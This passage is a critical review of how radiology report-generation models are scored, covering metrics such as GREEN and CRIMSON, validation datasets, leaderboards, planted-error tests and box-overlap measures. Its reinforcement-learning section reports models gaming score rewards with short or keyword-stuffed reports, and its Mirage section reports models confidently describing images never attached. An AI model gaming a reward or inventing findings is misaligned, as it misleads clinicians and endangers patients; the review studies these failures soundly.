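A language-model judge replaces the counting of words or labels with something closer to what the six radiologists did. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, built a widely used example. The software gives a language model the reference, the candidate and a description of the same six error categories. The model writes an explanation, lists the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each category, and lists the findings on which the two reports agree. A simple text search then extracts the counts, and the score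 is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0. Insignificant errors do not affect it.

The three candidates from the worked example show how this differs from the older scores. The reference has two findings, a small left effusion and no pneumothorax. Candidate A puts the fluid on the wrong side, so it has one match and one error and scores 0.50. Candidate B includes a false pneumothorax and also scores 0.50. Candidate C, which is correct but reworded, scores 1.00 and ranks first, provided that the model matches "minor fluid at the left lung base" to a small effusion.

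Sentences about normal findings still raise the score. Suppose the fifteen words about a normal heart and other normal findings add four matches. Candidate A now has five matches and one error, and its score rises from 0.50 to 0.83. A report stating that there is no effusion at all also gets 0.83.

Ostmeier and colleagues built GREEN so that hospitals could score reports on their own computers, without sending patients' reports to an outside company. They assembled 100,000 pairs of reports, some matched at random and others made by deleting sentences, changing findings or running a report-writing model. GPT-4 wrote an error analysis for each pair, and they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate these analyses. GREEN's standard for a clinically significant error therefore comes from GPT-4, which followed a written definition, and the researchers used radiologists' counts only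 to test the model.

On ReXVal, GREEN reached a tau of 0.63 against the radiologists' total error count, and RadCliQ-v1 reached 0.61. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals (0.56 to 0.69 and 0.55 to 0.66) largely overlap. The sum of the errors that GREEN listed did much better, with a tau of 0.79. Like the radiologists' totals, this sum includes insignificant errors and ignores matched findings, so it measures the same thing. The GREEN score leaves out insignificant errors and gives credit for matched findings.

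In a second test, closer to real use, two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays, each with two model-written reports, and chose the report they preferred. Ostmeier and colleagues dropped the cases on which the two disagreed. In the rest, GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score 62% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 75%. That interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they asked GPT-4 which report was better, it agreed with the radiologists in only 23% of cases.

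### Problems with ReXVal

ReXVal's web page lists 232 publications that cite it, but the dataset has only 50 reference reports, too few for small differences between scores to be meaningful. Yu and colleagues' original analysis gave confidence intervals less than 0.01 wide, which is not believable for 50 studies. Ostmeier and colleagues' intervals for the same pairs are more than ten times as wide. The values also differ between the two analyses, with BLEU's tau at 0.46 in one and 0.35 in the other, and RadGraph F1's at 0.46 and 0.57. Different versions of the scores presumably explain these shifts, which are larger than many of the improvements that later papers report.

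The choice of candidates is a more serious problem. The best BLEU matches in the training portion had an average BLEU score of 0.57, while the best report-writing model of the time averaged 0.09. For RadGraph F1, the figures were 0.68 and 0.11. The radiologists were counting errors in texts far closer to the reference than the reports models typically produced at the time. Yu and colleagues chose close matches because it is hard to list the errors in a report that has almost nothing in common with the reference. They warn that the set may not represent reports of lower quality.

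The selection of candidate reports may also favour newer scores such as GREEN. A report that ranks first out of some 185,000 on BLEU is likely to be one that BLEU overrates, and the same applies to the other three scores used to select candidates. GREEN was not used, so no candidate was chosen because GREEN overrated it.

Ostmeier and colleagues also compared the six radiologists' counts of significant errors with one another and found that two readers differed by an average of 0.83 errors per report. The average for each pair ranged from 0.50 to 1.37. GREEN's counts differed from those of individual radiologists by 1.02 on average, which is higher than the average difference between readers but within the range for pairs.

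This disagreement limits how high a score's tau can go, but the limit is hard to determine. Ostmeier and colleagues give agreement between experts as 0.48 to 0.64 in one place and 0.81 in another. The higher figure probably involves an average over several readers, which varies less than any single reader's count. GREEN's 0.63 looks as good as a radiologist when compared with the lower range, but clearly worse when compared with 0.81.

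Finally, some developers tuned their scores on the same data they used to validate them. Yu and colleagues fitted RadCliQ to the 200 pairs and then calculated its tau on the same pairs, so some of its lead over the individual scores comes from the fitting. Ostmeier and colleagues warn that new scores may overfit to ReXVal. This can happen even without formal fitting, if developers try several prompts and publish the one that does best.

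Other similar collections are also small. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* follows the ReXVal design with two radiologists. In *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues used 47 model-written reports and also showed their two radiologists the X-rays. Each radiologist found no errors in 29 of the reports, but BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores varied widely among reports with few errors. Differences in wording, as in Candidate C, probably explain this.

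### RadEval: error counts for model-written reports

Xu and colleagues released a larger collection with their RadEval software. It has 208 reference texts (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) from three datasets. Each reference has three candidates, written by CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model from the CheXpert Plus project. Board-certified radiologists added more than 450 labels for clinically significant errors, using the six ReXVal categories and a seventh for garbled language.

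Most scores correlated far more weakly with radiologists' error counts on RadEval than on ReXVal. The ReXVal columns below give tau against all errors, and the RadEval column gives tau against significant errors, with all 624 candidates pooled.

| Score | ReXVal (Yu and colleagues) | ReXVal (Ostmeier and colleagues) | RadEval (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | – | 0.56 | 0.04 |
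| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| SRR-BERT | – | – | 0.13 |
| GREEN | – | 0.63 | 0.18 |

On RadEval, the first four scores in the table have no detectable relation to the number of significant errors. The CheXbert score has a tau of −0.07, so reports with higher scores tended to have slightly more errors. GREEN is the best of the group, but its tau of 0.18 means it orders only about 59% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

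Pooling reports on different patients may understate how well the scores track errors, since one patient's X-ray may be much more complicated than another's. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison limited to candidates for the same study. GREEN hardly changed (0.20), while BERTScore and BLEU rose to 0.16 and 0.15. No score tracked the number of insignificant errors.

The results are more worrying when broken down by type of error. SRR-BERT and CheXbert correlated fairly well with the number of omissions, with taus of about 0.5, and GREEN reached 0.25. But for false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, no score had a tau distinguishable from zero. These categories include the invented pneumothorax and the effusion on the wrong side. This may also explain why CheXbert does badly overall. A report that lists many findings will omit few, which raises its CheXbert score,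 but it may also invent more.

### VERT and its fine-tuned judge

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested several language-model judges on the 148 findings sections from RadEval and on RaTE-Eval. RaTE-Eval covers nine types of imaging, and its experts gave each report an overall grade from 0 to 5 instead of counting errors.

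The team's own judge, VERT, is a slightly modified version of GREEN. The model still lists the errors, but it also gives an overall accuracy score itself, without a formula. Giving the model a scoring formula or a set of grading rules usually made its agreement with the experts worse.

The next table gives tau with GPT-4.1 mini as the underlying model, except in the last row. FineRadScore lists the lines of a report that need correcting and grades how serious each correction is. CRIMSON weights errors by their clinical importance.

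| Judge | RadEval (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (overall grades) |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN, sum of errors | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Bologna and colleagues report that VERT improves on GREEN by up to 26%. This is a relative gain, from 0.37 to 0.46, for a single model on one half of RaTE-Eval. On the chest X-rays in RadEval, the gain was 6% to 12%, depending on the underlying model. The team chose the prompt on half of each collection and checked it on the other half, a precaution the developers of RadCliQ had not taken. VERT kept its lead in that check.

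Of the scores in the table, the sum of errors agrees best with radiologists on RadEval, where they counted errors, and nearly worst on RaTE-Eval, where they graded the report as a whole. A score's tau therefore depends on what the researchers asked the radiologists to do. It also depends on the language model used to compute the score. GREEN has a tau of 0.33 here, but its within-study tau was only 0.20 when Xu and colleagues ran it on RadEval with a lightweight model.

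The last row shows a smaller judge that the team trained on 1,486 graded report pairs from RaTE-Eval. It needed 36 seconds for a test set that took Claude Opus 4.6 about 22 minutes, and it agreed with the experts better than any other judge. On RadEval, however, its tau was only 0.19. It had evidently learned how one group of experts grades reports, which helped little in predicting another group's error counts. FineRadScore and CRIMSON, both among the best on ReXVal, also did poorly on the two newer collections. One possible reason is overfitting to ReXVal. Another, for CRIMSON, is that it weights errors by importance, while the RadEval totals count every significant error equally.

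Newer or more elaborate models did not reliably agree better with radiologists. Claude Opus 4.6's tau on RaTE-Eval fell from 0.45 with little reasoning before its answer to 0.20 with a lot. On RadEval, most judge models counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more.

### Ranking models on ReXrank

Developers mostly use these scores to compare models rather than to rank individual reports. Comparing models is in principle easier, because random scoring errors on single reports cancel out over thousands of studies. But a systematic error, such as giving higher scores to a certain writing style, does not cancel out, because it benefits a model that writes in that style on every study.

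In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) scored 24 models this way on the leaderboard's private set of 10,000 studies. The table gives the positions of seven models, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ-v1 | GREEN | FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad-IU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 6= |
| MedVersa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3= | 1= |
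| VLCI-IU | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3= | 18 |
| CXRMate | 12= | 7= | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | 17 | 19 | 17 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4V | 23 | 17 | 23 | 10 | 22 |
| LLM-CXR | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

LLM-CXR ranks last on every score, and MedVersa ranks well on all of them. The order of the other models depends heavily on the score. MoERad-IU is first on BLEU-2, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ-v1 but eleventh on GREEN, and CXRMate is first on GREEN but twelfth on RadCliQ-v1.

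MoERad-IU's lead seems to come largely from normal X-rays. It had the highest BLEU and RadGraph F1 on normal studies, but ranked thirteenth on abnormal ones by FineRadScore. A hospital that chose it because it ranked first on RadCliQ-v1 would get a model that is especially good at writing normal reports in the expected style.

The two language-model judges, GREEN and FineRadScore, also rank the models differently from each other. VLCI-IU is joint third on GREEN and eighteenth on FineRadScore. On the Indiana collection, MAIRA-2 is third on FineRadScore and second to last on GREEN, a gap so large that it may reflect a software problem. Many of the differences in score are also tiny. The top ten models on FineRadScore are within 0.016 of each other, and the margin of error in the original ReXrank paper was about 0.02.

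Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 and 0.90 between RadCliQ-v1 and two older scores, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, on the Indiana collection. They suggest that these scores capture similar aspects of quality, which is true by construction because RadCliQ-v1 includes both RadGraph F1 and BERTScore. Agreement among these scores on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

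Rankings also change from hospital to hospital. MedVersa came first at several of the 30 sites the team compared, but between seventeenth and twentieth at three others. A high rank means only that a model did better than the others. In the team's error analysis, MedVersa's reports were free of significant errors in 89% of normal studies but only 43% of abnormal ones, the best result of any model.

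### A high correlation can hide a dangerous report

Suppose a score puts 100 reports in exactly the right order, with one exception. The report with the most errors, including a missed pneumothorax, gets the highest score of all. There are 4,950 pairs, and this report is in 99 of them, all in the wrong order. The other 4,851 pairs are in the right order:

τ = (4,851 − 99) / 4,950 = 0.96

This tau is far higher than any in the studies above, yet the most dangerous report has the best score. Tau measures agreement across a whole collection of reports, so it cannot show that any single high-scoring report is safe.

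The error counts are also a limited standard because, like the older scores, they don't account for urgency. A score could match the radiologists' totals perfectly and still not distinguish a missed pneumothorax from a missed small nodule.

A hospital that wanted to check high-scoring drafts less would need to know how many of them contain a dangerous error. Small collections are not enough to estimate this reliably. Even if radiologists checked 200 high-scoring reports and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Calculating the score would also require a reference report, which does not exist for a new patient until a radiologist has read the X-ray. Dangerous errors are rare in any sample small enough for radiologists to check, so some researchers insert them into reports and measure whether the score falls.

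## Experiments with planted errors, changed wording and missing images

A researcher who plants the errors can make as many wrong-sided effusions as the test needs, and knows where each one is. The researcher can also reword a report without changing its meaning, which should leave the score unchanged. If the X-ray is removed, a model that depends on it should score much lower.

### Planted errors

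In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to plant errors in Boston reports. They consulted three radiologists and settled on 12 types of error. Each altered report gets one content error (an invented finding, a denied finding or an extra device), one language error (a typo, a sound-alike word, a repetition or a contradiction) and one changed detail (a location, a severity, a measurement, or the name or position of a device). Software first searches the report for keywords, so that GPT-4o changes a measurement only where there is one.

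In one altered report, "severe acute pulmonary edema" became "No pulmonary edema", and the stated height of a breathing tube's tip above the point where the windpipe divides changed from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm. The impression still gave 4.3 cm, so the altered report contradicted itself. A clinician reviewed 100 altered reports and judged that a person or a model could plausibly have written 83 of them.

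Rao and colleagues mainly wanted material for training software that corrects reports, though they also suggested using it to check scores. Planting three errors at once makes that check hard to interpret, because if the score falls, nobody can tell whether the denied edema or the typo caused it.

In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite reports, changing one thing at a time. They tested 20 kinds of change, such as altering a location or leaving out a severity. For each kind, they made ten harmful versions and ten harmless ones, and clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. For example, changing a 3 cm mass to an 8 cm mass counts as harmful, while changing a tube's position from "within 1 cm" of a landmark to "within 0.9 cm" counts as harmless.

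A good score would be low for the harmful changes and high for the harmless ones. The table gives the averages out of 100. AlignScore is a general-purpose check of whether one text supports another.

| Score | Harmful changes | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78 | 42 |
| ROUGE-L | 88 | 66 |
| METEOR | 89 | 70 |
| BERTScore | 97 | 93 |
| AlignScore | 72 | 63 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81 | 59 |
| RaTEScore | 89 | 76 |
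| CheXbert F1 | 88 | 90 |
| GREEN | 74 | 75 |

Seven of the nine scores rate harmful changes as better than harmless ones, and the other two barely distinguish them. Part of this reversal comes from the test's design. Li and colleagues left plenty of unchanged text around each harmful change but often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered phrase. Unchanged text raises most scores, as the fifteen normal words did for Candidate A. When "severe cardiomegaly" becomes "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" with no surrounding text, BLEU has almost nothing to match, and its average for harmless changes of this kind was exactly 0. The test does show that these scores respond to how much text has changed rather than to the harm. Measuring the size of the reversal would require pairs with equal amounts of surrounding text.

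Some results don't depend on that choice. CheXbert F1 averaged 99.9 when the rewrite put a finding in the wrong place, which is consistent with its labels not recording location. GREEN's formula doesn't count insignificant errors, so harmless changes should leave the score at or near 100. It averaged 75, so the judge often treated a harmless difference as a significant error or failed to match the finding.

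Li and colleagues also altered four reports at five levels of severity, from a change of style to a contradiction. Every score rose between the second level (a trivial factual slip) and the third (one dangerous error), and again between the fourth (several dangerous errors) and the fifth (a contradiction). The team again attributes this to the amount of altered text, because a contradiction takes only one inserted sentence. Four reports is a very small sample, but all the scores moved in the same direction.

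Experiments like these prove that a score can miss a dangerous error, and they often reveal why. They cannot show how many dangerous reports get high scores in practice, because the researcher decides how often each error occurs. A third of the ReXErr reports deny a real finding because the sampling rule picks that error a third of the time. Suppose a score misses 40% of planted left-right errors. In 10,000 reports, it will miss 4 such errors if a model confuses left and right in 1 report out of 1,000, but 200 if the model does so in 1 report out of 20.

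### The same content in another hospital's style

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) used 40 reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The reports differed widely in style. The Taiwanese ones were full of abbreviations such as "Rt" and "r/o", and machine translation of the German ones had produced phrases like "no pneumothorax delineable".

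GPT-4 first rewrote each report in the style of the Boston collection, keeping the content. It then introduced errors into a few lines of the rewritten report to produce the candidate. The team scored each candidate twice, against the radiologist's original and against the restyled version. The errors are the same in both comparisons, so the two scores should match. The table gives the range of averages across the six hospitals.

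| Score | Against the original | Against the restyled version |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.13–0.25 | 0.69–0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.41–0.52 | 0.85–0.87 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.36–0.52 | 0.65–0.71 |
| CheXbert vector similarity | 0.57–0.70 | 0.74–0.83 |
| FineRadScore (lines to correct) | 3.6–4.9 | 3.3–4.6 |

Only the results from FineRadScore, the one language-model judge in the test, did not differ significantly between the two versions. Restyling the reference at least tripled the average BLEU-2 at every hospital except the one in Lebanon, where it rose from 0.25 to 0.69. In Saudi Arabia it rose more than fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.70.

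The gap overstates the effect of style alone. GPT-4 made each candidate by editing a few lines of the restyled report, so the two texts share whole sentences as well as a style. A real model trained on Boston reports would not match a reference so closely. Still, a model can score much lower at a new hospital without making more mistakes there.

Two doctors also counted the errors in the candidates. Banerjee and colleagues compared the counts with the scores using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on rank order. When candidates were scored against the original reports, BLEU-2 had a negative correlation at all six hospitals, from −0.20 to −0.48, so candidates with higher scores tended to have more errors. Perhaps long reports contain both more phrases that can match and more lines that can be wrong. FineRadScore's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.60,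 and from 0.52 to 0.78 once the references were restyled. Every other score had a negative correlation for at least one hospital, though with 40 reports per hospital, correlations within about 0.3 of zero could easily be due to chance.

One Australian candidate report had six errors, including an invented pneumothorax and a catheter entering on the wrong side. Its BLEU-2 was 0.42, well above the hospital's average of 0.23. In a Lebanese candidate report, the doctors counted only one error, an invented consolidation in a patient whose lungs were clear. The team therefore considers its RadGraph F1 of 0.35 unfairly low. A low score seems right to me for such a report, and the example better shows the weakness of counting errors without weighing them.

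### CRIMSON, a judge that weighs severity

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, built a language-model judge to do that weighing. GPT-5.2 reads the reference, the candidate and, when available, the patient's age and the indication. It lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each one a weight:

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs) |
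| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, consolidation, moderate effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

The patient's age can change a finding's level. Calcium in the wall of the aorta counts as benign at 75 but may be actionable at 25. Normal findings do not count, because radiologists differ widely in how many they mention.

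When both reports contain a finding, the judge checks eight details, among them location, severity, measurement and certainty. A mistake that could change treatment carries a penalty of 0.5, and a trivial one carries none. For a nodule under 6 mm, for example, a measurement has to be off by more than 2 mm to count. A matched finding with weight w and total penalty e earns a credit of w × w/(w + e). The score is then:

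S = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

If S is negative, the software replaces it with −A/(1 + A), where A is the weight of the false findings minus the credit, which keeps the score above −1. A perfect report scores 1. A report that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0, because a radiologist could have started from a normal template. A score below 0 means that correcting the draft would probably take more work than filling in the template.

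The candidates from the worked example show the difference from GREEN, assuming the judge gives the small effusion a weight of 0.5 and a pneumothorax a weight of 1.0.

| Candidate | GREEN | GREEN with fifteen normal words added | CRIMSON, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong side | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| B: invented pneumothorax | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| C: correct, reworded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
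| Effusion denied | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |

CRIMSON separates the errors that GREEN treats alike, and normal sentences no longer raise the score.

Its weights separate serious errors from minor ones within a report, but not always between reports, because the formula divides by the total weight of the reference. A model that misses a patient's only finding scores 0, whether that finding is a tension pneumothorax or an extra rib, so the two omissions count equally in an average over many patients. When the model puts a patient's only finding on the wrong side, the more serious error scores higher. A tension pneumothorax scores 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and a moderate effusion scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50.

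Baharoon and colleagues wrote RadJudge, a pass-fail test with 30 cases in ten categories. To pass a case, a score has to rank several candidate reports in the order that three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on, or rate them equally (within 0.01) where the radiologists saw no clinical difference. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases. GREEN passed 10; CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ-v1 passed 8 each; BERTScore passed 6, RadGraph 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. GREEN passed all three location cases but none of the cases on false findings or the relative importance of errors.

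CRIMSON's perfect result is less impressive than it looks because its designers also chose the cases, which they present as illustrations of its design principles. Three cases depend on the patient's age or indication, which the other scores do not take as input. The older scores' failures are still real, and many follow directly from their formulas.

RadPref, the team's second test, is closer to ordinary use. It pairs each of 100 reference reports with two candidate reports. Some candidates came from MedGemma, some were other patients' reports, and some were copies that a language model had edited. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists' preferences more closely than any other score in the test, and nearly as closely as the radiologists agreed with one another.

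So a judge that weighs severity can fix many of the failures above. It still depends on a reference report, which may omit findings, and on a language model that recognises errors and grades them correctly. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same kind of error, they gave it the same severity level in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. These percentages exclude any error the judge missed. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Results also vary from run to run, and the comparison on ReXVal used the average of five runs.

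The choice of model and test also seems to matter, since CRIMSON did poorly with GPT-4.1 mini in a comparison by Bologna and colleagues. Baharoon and colleagues have released a version of CRIMSON based on MedGemma that hospitals can run themselves. Its severity levels matched the radiologists' 74% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2.

### Reports written without evidence from the image

A score that compares two texts cannot show whether the model used the X-ray. Researchers therefore compare models with simple baselines, some of which ignore the image. In *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2020), Boag, Hsu and colleagues tried giving each patient a randomly chosen report, or the report of the patient with the most similar X-ray. They also generated text from n-gram statistics. Random but grammatical sentences had higher BLEU and CIDEr scores than the n-gram text, although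 the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. More sophisticated models still did best on both text scores and clinical accuracy. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (2020) found that naive methods came close to the best published models.

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, gave every patient the same report. They searched the training set for the report with the highest average BLEU-4, which described a chest without abnormalities. They also shuffled the output of three trained models, so that each patient got a report the model had generated for someone else. The results below are for the Indiana collection. Accuracy is the share of 14 labels on which the candidate and the reference agree.

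| Reports | BLEU-4 | BLEU-4, shuffled | Accuracy | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| One report for everyone | 0.130 | – | 0.910 | – |

The fixed report beat all three models on both measures, and shuffling made little difference. A second baseline joined the most frequent words and word pairs from the training reports. This produced ungrammatical nonsense, but it scored 0.337 on BLEU-2, compared with 0.231 for the best trained model.

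An accuracy of 0.910 is weak evidence of diagnostic skill because most labels are negative for most patients. A report that marks every abnormality as absent agrees with the reference on about 12 of the 14 labels even when the patient has one abnormality. F1 does not count shared negatives, so the same report would score 0 on every abnormality label. ROUGE-L was also higher for all three trained models than for the fixed report.

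These models are long out of date, and newer ones do respond to the image. When Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced the X-ray with a blank image in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, models including MAIRA-2 and MedGemma wrote reports without abnormal findings. The abnormal findings they report evidently depend on the image to some extent, but a safe system would have refused to write a report. A fluent normal report also tends to do well on average scores.

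Liu and colleagues then tested single findings, using outlines of the abnormal area to make two altered images. One blacks out everything except the abnormal area, and the other blacks out only that area. A report on the first image earns credit if it gets the target finding right, and loses some for each unrelated finding it mentions. The team found that its own model, CheXLoc, was sensitive to the relevant regions. However, normal training data doesn't include X-rays with black patches, so the patch itself may cause some of the change in the reports.

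### Answering questions without the image

Question answering is a different task because the question often names the finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept the question fixed but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite.

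LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whichever kind of X-ray the team swapped in. Four systems did use the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they changed only 48% to 60% of the answers they had originally got right. One of these four was a simple classifier that received no question text.

A text-only version of MedGemma answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, outscoring two of the systems that received images. On the questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered yes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on present and absent findings, removes that advantage. On questions that require the image, the text-only model had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, and the best multimodal system had 63.4%. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and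 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading general models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking about images without attaching any. The models often described the missing image confidently and in detail, which the team calls a mirage. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, including chest X-rays, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. If an image fails to upload, the user could still receive a diagnosis.

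Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Random guessing explains some of this, since a model with 70% accuracy on a yes-or-no test would keep 71% of it by guessing. But it doesn't explain all of it. On a medical test with five options per question, where guessing would score about 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them.

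The team also trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written. Asadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such benchmarks cannot establish that models use the images, though they do not claim that models never do.

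These results don't measure how often models fail at report writing, where the model has to come up with the finding itself. But the indication can offer a similar hint. If it mentions heart failure, an enlarged heart and an effusion are good guesses even without the image.

### Training a model to raise its score

Training can expose a score's weaknesses even without planted errors. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports for the same X-ray, software scores them against the reference report, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If an easy change raises the score without improving the report, the model may well learn to make it.

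Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, compared four rewards on their chest X-ray model, RadVLM. Rewarding RadGraph F1 improved only RadGraph F1 and produced very short reports. Rewarding RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU (a relative of BLEU) improved all seven scores they measured. The next table shows the effect of the RadCliQ reward on RadVLM and on Qwen3-VL, a general model without special training on X-rays. Lower RadCliQ scores are better.

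| Model | RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1, macro | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1.67 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, after reward | 1.05 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| RadVLM | 1.14 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| RadVLM, after reward | 0.86 | 25.8 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.42 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 21.3 |

After training with the reward, Qwen3-VL overtook the original RadVLM on RadCliQ and RadGraph F1. Its macro CheXbert F1, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones, barely changed and stayed far below RadVLM's. Qwen3-VL had probably learned to write like the reference reports much faster than it learned to find disease. MAIRA-2 has the highest macro F1 in the table but a worse RadCliQ than either model trained with the reward.

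GREEN was not part of the reward, so its rise is better evidence of real improvement, though not proof. GREEN can also rise when reports get longer, a problem Gundersen and colleagues point out for two of their other rewards. All seven measures are automatic, so they don't show whether radiologists would prefer the retrained model's reports.

*REVA-PO* (2026) describes how a string of common medical keywords can get a higher RadGraph F1 than a more readable, useful report. Models trained with RadGraph F1 as the reward did worse on the other scores than models trained on BLEU-4, which at least favours coherent phrases. In *EditGRPO* (2025), rewarding only RadGraph and RaTEScore cut the macro CheXbert F1 on Indiana reports from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a CheXbert reward raised CheXbert F1 and lowered the other scores only slightly.

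Developers now often combine rewards for this reason. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses four. One is a CheXbert reward that gives rare findings extra weight, and another is the average of three versions of RadGraph F1. Combining rewards leaves a model fewer easy ways to raise its total. However, both of these rewards still compare its report with a single radiologist's text, and neither gives a missed pneumothorax extra weight for being urgent.

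## What the location scores count, worked by hand

Location scores, like text scores, reduce several kinds of error to one number, which depends heavily on which cases the researchers include. Most location scores start from the overlap between two boxes.

### Overlap between two boxes

Let P be the area of the predicted box, T the area of the true box (the radiologist's) and I the area they share. Intersection over union is the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together:

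IoU = I / (P + T − I)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the two boxes are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. Mean IoU averages these scores over all phrases. Accuracy at a threshold is the share of phrases whose IoU reaches a chosen value, usually 0.5.

Two simpler ratios show how a box is wrong. Intersection over the predicted box, I/P, falls when the model marks tissue outside the finding. Intersection over the true box, I/T, falls when the model leaves part of the finding unmarked.

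Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels. Three quite different predictions all have an IoU of 0.25:

| Predicted box | IoU | I/P | I/T | Centre inside true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 by 200, centred on the true box | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 50 by 50, in the middle of the true box | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 100 by 100, shifted 60 pixels sideways | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |

The large box contains the whole finding and three times as much other tissue. The small box lies within the finding, so a doctor who looked there would see part of it. The shifted box is the right size but lies mostly beside the finding. This is probably the worst of the three errors, but all three boxes get the same IoU.

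Size alone limits the score. If the predicted box has r times the area of the true box, with r above 1, the shared area cannot exceed T and the union cannot be smaller than P, which is rT. Therefore:

IoU ≤ T / rT = 1/r

A box with four times the right area cannot score above 0.25, however well centred it is. At a threshold of 0.5, any box with more than twice the right area fails, and a box reaches twice the area when each side is only about 41% too long. The same limits apply to a box whose area is too small by the same factor.

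A margin of extra pixels lowers IoU more for small findings than for large ones. If a model leaves 5 pixels on every side of a nodule 20 pixels across, its box is 30 by 30 and the IoU is 400/900 = 0.44, which counts as a failure. The same margin around a heart 200 pixels across gives 40,000/44,100 = 0.91.

### Points, rankings and heat maps

The pointing game ignores size. The model produces a heat map, software finds the hottest pixel, and the prediction is a hit if that pixel lies inside the true box:

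pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

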